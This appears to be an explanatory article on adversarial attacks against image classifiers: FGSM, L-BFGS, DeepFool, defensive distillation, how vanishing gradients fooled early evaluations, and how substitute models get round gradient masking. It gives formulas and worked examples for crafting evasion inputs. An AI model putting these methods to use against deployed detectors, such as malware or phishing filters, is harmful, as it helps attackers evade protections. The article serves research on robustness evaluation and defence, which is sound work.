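# Gradient-based attacks on classifiers (FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner) and their use in developing defences

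## What an attack on a classifier does and what it can show

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat", "dog" or "fox" for a photograph. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a trained classifier get it wrong. An adversarial attack is a procedure for finding one. The change is often too faint for a person to notice. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes, includes a photograph of a pig that a network labels an airliner after invisible noise is added.

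Research in this field has relied mainly on three attacks: the Fast Gradient Sign Method (2014), the Carlini-Wagner attack (2016) and Projected Gradient Descent (2017). Researchers use them to test defences and, in adversarial training, to build them. All three act on a finished model, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls such attacks evasion attacks. Its terminology report, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes them from poisoning attacks, which corrupt a model during training.

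Researchers study attacks on classifiers for security and to find rare failures, which an attack searches for directly. Random testing can easily miss them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure.

### Scores, probabilities and loss

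From an image's pixel values, a neural network classifier computes one score per class, called a logit. Given a photograph of a cat, a network with three classes might produce logits of 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 1.0 for fox. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all three. Here the powers are about 54.6, 12.2 and 2.7, their sum is 69.5, and the probabilities are about 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04 (rounding pushes the total slightly over 1). The network predicts the class with the largest probability, which is always the one with the largest logit.

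Training requires a single number that measures how wrong the network is on this photograph. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. For the cat, the loss is −ln(0.786), or about 0.24. If the photograph had shown a dog, the loss for the same output would have been −ln(0.175), or about 1.74. The loss is near zero when the network gives the correct class almost all the probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

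A gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each number in a set changes slightly. For a classifier, those numbers can be the parameters θ, which are the internal weights that training adjusts, or the pixels of the input photograph. Training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters to change them in the direction that lowers the loss, while the photograph stays fixed. An attack keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the photograph in the direction that raises the loss. Both gradients are computed by the same method, so anyone who can train a network can also compute its input gradient.

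Suppose a small change to the pixels of the cat photograph shifts the logits to 3.0, 3.2 and 1.0. The probabilities become about 0.42, 0.52 and 0.06, the loss rises from 0.24 to 0.86, and the predicted class changes to "dog".

The attacker uses the gradient of the loss because nearly every tiny change to a pixel leaves the predicted class unchanged, so the gradient of the class is zero almost everywhere. The loss responds to tiny changes, but raising it does not always change the prediction, which is the attacker's goal. With three classes, the prediction is correct whenever the correct class has a probability above one half (a loss below 0.69) and wrong whenever that probability is below one third (a loss above 1.10). In between, the prediction depends on how the remaining probability is split between the other two classes.

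### Measuring the change

The change itself is the perturbation, written δ, so that the altered input is x + δ. Researchers usually scale pixel values to run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), and x + δ has to stay within that range or it is no longer an image. To say how large a perturbation is, they use one of three distances, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out as follows:

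- L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, max |δᵢ|.
- L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(Σ δᵢ²).
- L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ at all.

The L0, L2 and L∞ distances can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. In a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, turning one pixel from black to white gives an L0 distance of 1, an L2 distance of 1 and an L∞ distance of 1. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.03 gives an L0 distance of 784, an L2 distance of 0.84 and an L∞ distance of 0.03. The single-pixel change is much smaller by L0 but larger by L2 and L∞. None of the three distances matches human perception perfectly, as Carlini and Wagner point out.

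The budget, ε, is the largest size that a perturbation may have under the chosen distance. MNIST consists of small grey images of handwritten digits in ten classes, CIFAR-10 of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The standard L∞ budgets are 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the values used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) to train and test networks. Computers store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each value by up to eight steps, or about 3% of the range. The MNIST budget is about ten times larger, but a white stroke on a black background stays legible after a shift of 0.3. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defences, kept 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and added a budget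 of 0.5 for L2 distance and an L∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet. All these budgets are meant to be small enough that no perturbation within them changes what the picture shows.

### What the attacker wants, knows and may do

The distance measure and the budget together define what the attacker may do. A full threat model also covers the attacker's knowledge and goals. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker with no limits could replace the picture. An attack must also stay within the threat model to refute the claim. If a defence is claimed to withstand L2 perturbations of up to 1.5, an adversarial example outside that limit may be interesting, but it does not break the defence.

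In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters, and so can compute the input gradient exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the parameters or gradients and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. The reason for granting white-box access is Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that the designer of a system should assume the enemy knows how it works. A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box attacker within the same budget, but the reverse does not hold.

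A black-box attacker can train a substitute model, attack it with full access, and try the resulting examples on the real target. This often works because adversarial examples tend to transfer, meaning that those that fool one model also fool others. It is usually less effective than attacking the target with direct access. Mądry and colleagues tested both approaches on a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist adversarial examples. A seven-step attack using the network's own gradients left 50.0% of the test images correctly classified, compared with 64.2% when the same attack used the gradients of an independently trained copy.

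An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the particular wrong class the attacker chose. The difference matters in practical uses such as malware detection, where an attacker wants the detector to label a malicious program harmless and gains nothing if it labels a harmless program malicious.

Small L∞ or L2 perturbations poorly represent what most real attackers do. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using gradients. Carlini and colleagues concede that the standard threat model is highly limited, but defend it by arguing that a model that fails even this test will almost certainly fail under more realistic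 conditions. That seems a fair defence of the test as a minimum requirement, but it does not show that a model that passes is safe in use.

### Two ways to pose the problem

Attackers can put their task to a computer in two forms, and Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, sort the whole literature of gradient attacks by this choice. A fixed-budget attack raises the loss as far as it can without exceeding ε:

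maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ in [0, 1]

Here L is the loss, y is the correct class, and p is ∞, 2 or 0 according to the distance. The Fast Gradient Sign Method and Projected Gradient Descent are of this kind. A minimum-norm attack, such as Carlini-Wagner, looks instead for the smallest perturbation that changes the class:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ over δ, subject to class(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ in [0, 1]

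In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a target class t, and the condition becomes class(x + δ) = t. The fixed-budget version lowers the loss for t instead of raising the loss for y.

A fixed-budget attack either succeeds or fails on each image at one value of ε. A minimum-norm attack returns a distance for each image, which gives the result at every ε. Suppose that a minimum-norm attack on five test images returns L∞ distances of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09, where the 0 belongs to an image that the model misclassifies even when it is unaltered. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images classified correctly, is 80%. Robust accuracy, the share still classified correctly under attack within a stated budget, is 40% at 8/255 (about 0.031), because only the last two distances exceed that budget. At 0.06 it is 20%.

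The drop can be much steeper on real models. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, a one-step attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained MNIST network from 99.2% on clean images to 6.4%.

### What success and failure prove

A successful attack is easy to check. Anyone with the model can run it on the altered image, confirm that the predicted class is wrong, and measure the image's distance from the original. These checks establish the weakness regardless of how the attacker found the image.

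A failed attack is much harder to interpret than a successful one. Strictly, robust accuracy counts an image only if no perturbation within the budget changes its class, and nobody can try them all. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and within a budget of 8/255 each can take up to 17 whole-number levels, which makes up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ candidate images. Exact methods that avoid trying every candidate do not scale to large networks either. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves it efficiently in general) even for networks with a single layer. An attack examines only a tiny part of this space, so when it finds nothing, the image may be safe or the attack may have missed a perturbation that works.

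The accuracy that a model keeps under an attack is therefore an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. In the five-image example, a better attack might find a perturbation of 0.03 for the fourth image, instead of 0.05. Measured robust accuracy at 8/255 would then fall from 40% to 20%. No further attack could raise it again, because the perturbations already found would still work. Each distance is likewise an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that would cause a misclassification.

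A stronger attack gives a tighter upper bound on a classifier's worst-case accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks was 87.3% accurate on clean images. With the same perturbation budget each time, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under the seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. All three figures are correct upper bounds, and 45.8% is the tightest.

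The error can be far larger than ten points. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper, by Uri Shaham, Yutaro Yamada and Sahand Negahban, which reported 70% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.7 after testing with only a one-step attack. An attacker who may move every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must then give every image the same answer, which is right one time in ten if there are ten equally common classes. The 70% figure was a valid upper bound on the model's accuracy under attack, but almost useless as a measure of it. A reader could not have detected this from the number alone, and the problem remains with current methods. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a high robust accuracy may reflect a strong defence or merely a weak attack. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because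 the claim is that no attack works, including those that nobody has thought of yet.

Only a proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. Some methods calculate how far the logits could move under any perturbation within the budget. If the correct class keeps the highest logit throughout, no attack within that budget can succeed on that image, and the share of images with such a certificate is a lower bound. The calculation has to allow for larger logit changes than the network can actually produce. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a loose certificate can fail on a model that is in fact robust.

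The lower bound from certificates and the upper bound from attacks may be far apart. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) studies text classifiers under word substitution. For an ordinarily trained Mamba model, a network that reads text in sequence, certificates covered 0% of the test documents and attacks left about 50% correctly classified, so the model's robust accuracy could be anywhere between those figures.

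## The Fast Gradient Sign Method, 2013 to 2015

Two papers from 2013 showed how to attack a classifier with its input gradient. In one of them, a computer security paper called *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* and first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) studied an attacker who wants a detector to accept a malicious file as harmless. The detector computes a score g(x) and labels the file malicious if the score is zero or higher. The attacker changes the file in small steps, each in the direction that lowers g(x) fastest. If a step takes the file beyond a fixed distance from the original, the algorithm moves it back to the edge of the permitted region.

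Biggio and colleagues tried this on PDF files, each represented by its counts of about 100 keywords. Deleting content can corrupt a PDF, so they let the attacker only add keywords. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. An attacker without access to the detector did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files the detector had labelled.

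Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, but much of this apparent robustness came from a weakness in the attack. The networks' scores were almost flat far from the boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, many more attacks succeeded.

### The L-BFGS attack

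The other paper dealt with images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" and looked for the smallest L2 perturbation that would make a network output a chosen class t. Since the predicted class has no useful gradient, they replaced that requirement with the loss for t:

minimise c‖δ‖₂ + L(θ, x + δ, t) over δ, subject to x + δ in [0, 1]

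The constant c sets how heavily distance from the original image is penalised. If c is too high, the image stays close to the original and keeps its class, and if it is too low, the class changes but the perturbation is larger than necessary. The attacker has to solve the problem repeatedly with different values of c to find the one that gives the smallest successful perturbation. Each attempt uses box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from a series of gradients.

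This nested search made the attack slow. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) reported in *DeepFool* that it took more than 50 seconds per image on a 2015 laptop for one CIFAR-10 network. At that rate, attacking the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take nearly six days.

The attack worked on every network and every image that Szegedy and colleagues tried. On small MNIST networks, a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

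The examples also transferred between networks that had no training data in common. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training set and attacked one of them. The resulting images raised the other network's error rate from 2.1% to 5.9%. Enlarging the perturbations to about 0.1 per pixel raised it to 43%, while random noise of that size produced an error rate of only 2.7%.

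Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered through the space of images. A random image would almost never fall into a pocket, but every image would have one close by, much as every real number has a rational number close to it. They attributed the pockets to the highly nonlinear way a deep network computes its output.

### One step along the sign of the gradient

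Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took the opposite view, that networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear. If so, an attacker can treat the loss as a linear function of the pixels and find the best perturbation without a search. Write gᵢ for the input gradient at pixel i. For small changes,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

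The first term on the right is fixed, so the attacker must maximise the sum while keeping every |δᵢ| at or below ε. An L∞ constraint limits each pixel separately, so the attacker can choose each δᵢ independently. The best choice is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. This gives δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ), and the predicted rise in the loss is ε Σ|gᵢ|.

Suppose three pixels have gradients of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.01, and each may change by at most 0.1. The sign rule changes them by 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, which is predicted to raise the loss by 0.071. A step along the gradient itself, scaled so that its largest entry is 0.1, changes them by 0.1, −0.04 and 0.002. Its predicted rise is smaller, at 0.058, because it leaves most of the allowed change to the second and third pixels unused.

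The sign appears only because the budget is L∞. An L2 budget limits the combined change across all pixels, so the best direction is the gradient itself. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives both cases from one rule. The largest first-order rise in the loss under an Lp budget is ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For p = ∞, q = 1, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum Σ|gᵢ| found above.

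The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) applies the sign rule once. In its untargeted form it is

x′ = clip(x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)))

where ∇ₓL is the input gradient and "clip" sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. The targeted form lowers the loss for the chosen class t, so the sign in front of ε changes:

x′ = clip(x − ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t)))

One choice of target in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) is the class to which the network gives the lowest probability.

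The solution to the linear problem remains optimal after clipping. If a pixel has a value of 0.95 and a positive gradient, a budget of 0.1 would take it to 1.05. Clipping stops it at 1, the best valid value.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation exactly. The classifier computes a score s = w·x + b from weights w and a constant b. With labels y of +1 and −1, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−ys)), which rises as ys falls, so the attacker needs to make ys as small as possible. Within the budget, the perturbation δᵢ = −εy·sign(wᵢ) does this, lowering ys by ε Σ|wᵢ|. The input gradient of the loss is a positive number times −yw, so FGSM gives the same perturbation, although its linear approximation may inaccurately estimate how much the loss rises.

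### Why small changes add up

A linear score also shows why a change too faint to notice can have a large effect. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, as in MNIST, every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and ε is 0.1. Under the sign perturbation, each pixel moves the score by 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 in the same direction, for a total of 784 × 0.002, or about 1.57.

Random noise that adds or subtracts 0.1 at each pixel also changes the score by 0.002 per pixel, but these changes mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about √784 × 0.002, or 0.056. The sign perturbation has the same L∞ and L2 size but changes the score √784, or 28, times as much.

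If the original score is 1.0 in favour of the correct class, logistic regression gives that class a probability of 0.73. The noise typically changes this probability by about 0.01. The sign perturbation reduces it to 0.36, so the classifier misclassifies the input.

With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the sign perturbation moves the score by εmn, while random noise moves it by roughly εm√n. Goodfellow and colleagues called the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary picture. The classifier responds to a faint pattern that matches its weights, even though the rest of the image is much stronger.

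Training on noisy images gives little protection because random noise rarely shifts an image in a direction that causes errors. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with either +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a similar network trained without noise.

### The attack results of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on several kinds of model, none of which had any defence:

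| Model | Test images | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not reported |
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not reported |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
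| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression model had an error rate of 1.6% on unaltered 3s and 7s. Averaging the predictions of twelve maxout networks, neural networks in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, did not protect them from the attack, although each had started from different random weights. A perturbation aimed at one of the twelve still gave the group an error rate of 87.9%.

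The table's MNIST budget of 0.25 produces a plainly visible change. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that each pixel essentially records ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits easily. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applies to preprocessed images whose values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not a tenth of the brightness range and is not comparable with the later standard of 8/255. The attack could also work with a much smaller budget. On an ImageNet photograph, an ε equal to the smallest step in an 8-bit image was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time.

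### The linear explanation and its critics

When Goodfellow and colleagues called deep networks linear, they meant that the networks behave almost linearly over the short distances that matter to an attack. A purely linear network would be no more powerful than logistic regression, but designers choose units that are close to linear because they are easier to train. A rectified linear unit, for example, passes a positive input on unchanged and otherwise outputs zero.

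Goodfellow et al.'s main evidence for the linear explanation of adversarial examples was the success of a one-step linear attack. They also moved an MNIST image along the FGSM direction and recorded the logits of a maxout network. The logits changed almost linearly with ε, and the network misclassified the image over a wide range of ε. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, since the image should leave such a pocket almost as soon as it enters.

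Near-linearity could also explain transfer, if different networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues tested examples made for a maxout network on two other models. When the maxout network and a linear softmax classifier were both wrong, they picked the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and a radial basis function network, whose output is high only near learned reference points and is far from linear, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity did not account for all the shared mistakes. By 2016 Carlini and Wagner thought the linear hypothesis appeared to be true.

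In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected that the dimension argument considers only the change in the score. If the weights and pixel values keep their typical sizes as an image gains pixels, the score also grows in proportion to n, and the relative change stays the same. To test this, they enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear SVM at each size. Misclassifying 99% of the digits took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the classifier was not noticeably more fragile with 51 times as many inputs.

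They also trained a linear SVM that had no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black for one class and white for the other. The SVM ignored the left half, so an attacker who followed its gradient had to turn the right half grey before the classification changed. By then, a person would also see an image halfway between the classes. Linearity is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples, even with 10,000 inputs.

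Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reached a conclusion between these positions. Designers normally give a network smaller initial weights when it has more inputs, with a typical size proportional to 1/√n for n inputs. The effect of the sign perturbation then grows with √n rather than n, so going from 784 pixels to 40,000 multiplies it by about 7 instead of 51. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to as many as 256 by copying pixels, and trained a network at each size. Accuracy on clean images did not change, but the summed size of the input gradient grew with √n even after training, and vulnerability rose with it.

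The two enlargement experiments seem to conflict, probably because of regularisation, which is any pressure during training towards simpler or smoother solutions. An SVM penalises large weights, so when one pixel becomes 51 near-copies, it can divide the old weight among them and keep Σ|wᵢ| the same. Ordinary training of a deep network apparently does not do this. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues regularised their networks more strongly by training them on adversarial examples, the dependence on image size weakened and eventually disappeared.

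Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is known as boundary tilting. Real images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier's boundary can tilt along a direction in which the data barely vary without changing how it classifies real images, but the tilted boundary may then pass very close to all of them. In one of their calculations, where the variance in one direction is a millionth of that in the other, tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the class of only 0.2% of the data. They attributed the strongest adversarial examples to overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training set, and expected proper regularisation to prevent these examples.

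An experiment by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) made overfitting an unlikely general cause of adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they chose a random target class for each CIFAR-10 training image, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. For example, a picture of a dog with an invisible perturbation towards "cat" became a training example for "cat". To a person, the new labels looked wrong.

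A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for random guessing. The perturbations must have contained patterns that distinguish cats from other animals in ordinary photographs, because the new network had almost nothing else to learn from.

A little of the visible content might also have shifted towards the new labels, so Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fixed rule that gave all images of each class the same wrong label. The visible content was now consistently paired with a wrong label, but the new network still classified 43.7% of normal test images correctly.

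They call such patterns non-robust features. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature f(x) is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average over the data. It is robust if that average stays positive even when an attacker applies the worst perturbation within the budget to each image. A useful but non-robust feature improves accuracy on clean images and reduces it under attack. Ordinary training optimises only for accuracy, so it does not discourage a network from using non-robust features. This also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained separately on similar data tend to learn the same features.

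Ilyas and colleagues objected to the linear explanation because some adversarial examples exist where the loss is not close to linear, and because less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. They did not claim that non-robust features cause every adversarial example, and they cited Preetum Nakkiran's construction of examples that do not use such features.

The cause of adversarial examples was still an open question in 2026. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points to another cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. An attacker can then disturb one feature by changing others that overlap with it. Experiments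 on toy models and on the image network ResNet18 indicated that this overlap is at least one cause.

The linear account is most convincing as a description of how an attack works. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the size of a network's input gradient predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly, even to multi-step attacks. But the linear account does not explain why training leaves a network with large gradients in directions that people cannot see. Non-robust features offer a partial explanation that is compatible with the linear account.

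### What the method gives up for speed

FGSM needs only one input gradient per image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured 0.18 seconds for FGSM on the CIFAR-10 network for which L-BFGS took more than 50 seconds. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted this speed partly to generate new adversarial examples throughout training, which had been impractical with L-BFGS.

Carlini and Wagner stress that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than optimal. It does not search for the smallest perturbation, but changes every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the full ε, except where clipping limits the change, even if a fraction of ε would change the class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared it with their own attack, DeepFool, which searches for a small perturbation. For a linear classifier with score f(x) = w·x + b, the smallest L2 change that reaches the boundary is −f(x)w/‖w‖₂². DeepFool applies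 this formula to a linear approximation of the network, updates the image, and repeats until the class changes.

On the same CIFAR-10 network, the average FGSM perturbation had 12% of the L2 length of the image, compared with 2.4% for L-BFGS and 2.3% for DeepFool, which took 1.1 seconds. On GoogLeNet, FGSM's perturbations were about 25 times as large as DeepFool's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FGSM, which limits the L∞ norm of its changes and spreads them over the whole image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used a single ε for all images, the smallest that caused 90% of them to be misclassified, so images that needed only small changes received far larger ones.

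FGSM also does not reliably find the most damaging perturbation within its budget, except for models such as logistic regression. The gradient describes the loss only near the original image. Suppose that changing one pixel by δ changes the loss by δ − 10δ². The slope is positive at δ = 0, so FGSM with a budget of 0.1 raises the pixel by 0.1, which leaves the loss unchanged. Raising the pixel by 0.05 would have increased the loss by 0.025. An attack that takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one can find that point. On some datasets, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could not get FGSM to fool a network on every image even with a very large budget.

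## Defensive distillation and the Carlini-Wagner attack, 2015 to 2017

A defence can stop FGSM by disrupting that one approximate attack, without making the model more robust. The same uncertainty applied to defensive distillation, a training method that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). It cut the success rate of the attack they tested on MNIST from about 95% to less than 0.5%. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner built an attack that succeeded on every image they tried, with or without the defence.

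### Training at a high temperature

Distillation began as a way to compress networks. A large network, the teacher, labels the training images with its own probabilities, and a smaller network trains on those labels. For a badly written 7, the teacher might give a probability of 0.6 to "7" and 0.4 to "1". These soft labels carry more information than the single label "7" because they also show that the two digits look alike.

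Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size and adds a constant T, the temperature, to the softmax function:

probability of class i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i, and T = 1 gives the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. At T = 100, the earlier logits of 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 1.0 for fox give probabilities of 0.338, 0.333 and 0.328, instead of 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04.

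The defender takes four steps:

1. Train the teacher on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run the teacher on every training image at the same temperature and record its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, still at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network, the distilled one, to classify new images.

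Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to prevent overconfident predictions and so produce a smoother classifier. They also calculated that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to each pixel. They argued that the trained weights would preserve this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, but acknowledged that this needed further analysis.

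### The evidence for the defence

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), which some of them had developed earlier. JSMA is a targeted attack designed to change as few pixels as possible. It computes how each pixel affects each class, picks the pair of pixels that most favours the target class over the others, and sets both to an extreme value. It repeats this until the network outputs the target class or the attack reaches its limit, which was 112 altered values in these tests.

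They took 100 test images from each dataset and tried to make the network misclassify each image as each of the nine wrong classes, for 900 attempts per network. At a distillation temperature of T = 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

The temperature accounted for nearly all of the effect. With distillation at T = 1, the attack still succeeded 91% of the time on MNIST and 92.78% on CIFAR-10. In *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, Katzir and Elovici (2019) found that the soft labels were unnecessary. They trained a single network at a high temperature, reset the temperature to 1, and got about the same accuracy and resistance to attack as with the full procedure.

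Papernot and colleagues also reported that the attack had to change an average of 14.08% of the pixels in an MNIST image, up from 1.55% without the defence. But the attack could change at most 112 pixels, which is 14.3% of a 784-pixel image. The higher average therefore probably reflects attempts that reached this limit, and is a poor measure of how far away the nearest adversarial examples were.

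The other main evidence was the size of the gradients. On the distilled CIFAR-10 network, the average gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 8 for the undistilled network. Papernot and colleagues took this as a sign of a smoother, more robust model. They left tests with L-BFGS and FGSM to future work, and saw no clear way for an attacker who knew about the defence to adapt to it.

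### Why the gradients vanished

At T = 100, a network with logits of 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0 assigns nearly equal probabilities to the three classes, so the training loss is high. Training can lower the loss by making the logits about 100 times larger, which cancels the division by 100. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST, where the absolute values of a network's ten logits added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with distillation at T = 100.

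When the defender sets the temperature back to 1, the softmax no longer scales the enlarged logits back down. In the three-class example, the logits are 400, 250 and 100, so the softmax gives "dog" a probability of about e⁻¹⁵⁰, or 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶. The smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the probability to zero. The output becomes exactly 1 for cat and 0 for dog and fox.

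This removes the gradient that an untargeted attack needs. The cross-entropy loss changes with each logit at a rate of pᵢ − yᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of class i and yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For the original logits, the three rates are −0.21, 0.18 and 0.04. For the enlarged logits, all three are zero because the computed probabilities are 1, 0 and 0. To get the input gradient, the computer multiplies these rates by the effect of each pixel on each logit, so the gradient is zero at every pixel.

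Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't make the predictions any safer, because the largest logit stays the largest and every image, clean or adversarial, gets the same prediction as before. Multiplying the last-layer weights of an ordinary network would have the same effect. FGSM would stop working, but every adversarial example would remain.

The logits still contain the information that softmax has lost. The gap between the cat and dog logits is 400 − 250 = 150, and it changes at a rate of 1 with the cat logit and −1 with the dog logit, however large the gap is. An attacker can follow the gradient of this gap, or divide the logits by 100 before applying softmax, which restores the original probabilities and their gradients.

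The rising confidence of the distilled networks was an early sign of this saturation. Papernot and colleagues measured average confidence on CIFAR-10, counting each misclassified image as zero. At T = 20, the average was 81.06% and the network's accuracy was 81.39%, so its average confidence on correctly classified images was about 99.6%.

### Gradient masking

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) introduced the term gradient masking in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. A model with masked gradients still has adversarial examples, but it has no useful gradients for an attacker to follow. Rounding is one cause, and later defences introduced others, such as random or non-differentiable steps.

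*Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) uses a thought experiment to show why gradient masking is a weak defence. If a classifier outputs only the most likely class instead of probabilities, the attacker has no gradient to follow, but the classifier still misclassifies every image it did before. The attacker can find such images by attacking a substitute model.

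In their black-box experiments, Papernot and colleagues trained distilled MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when they applied it directly to these networks. They then trained an undistilled substitute network on labels obtained by querying the distilled network. FGSM examples made on the substitute fooled the distilled network at every temperature.

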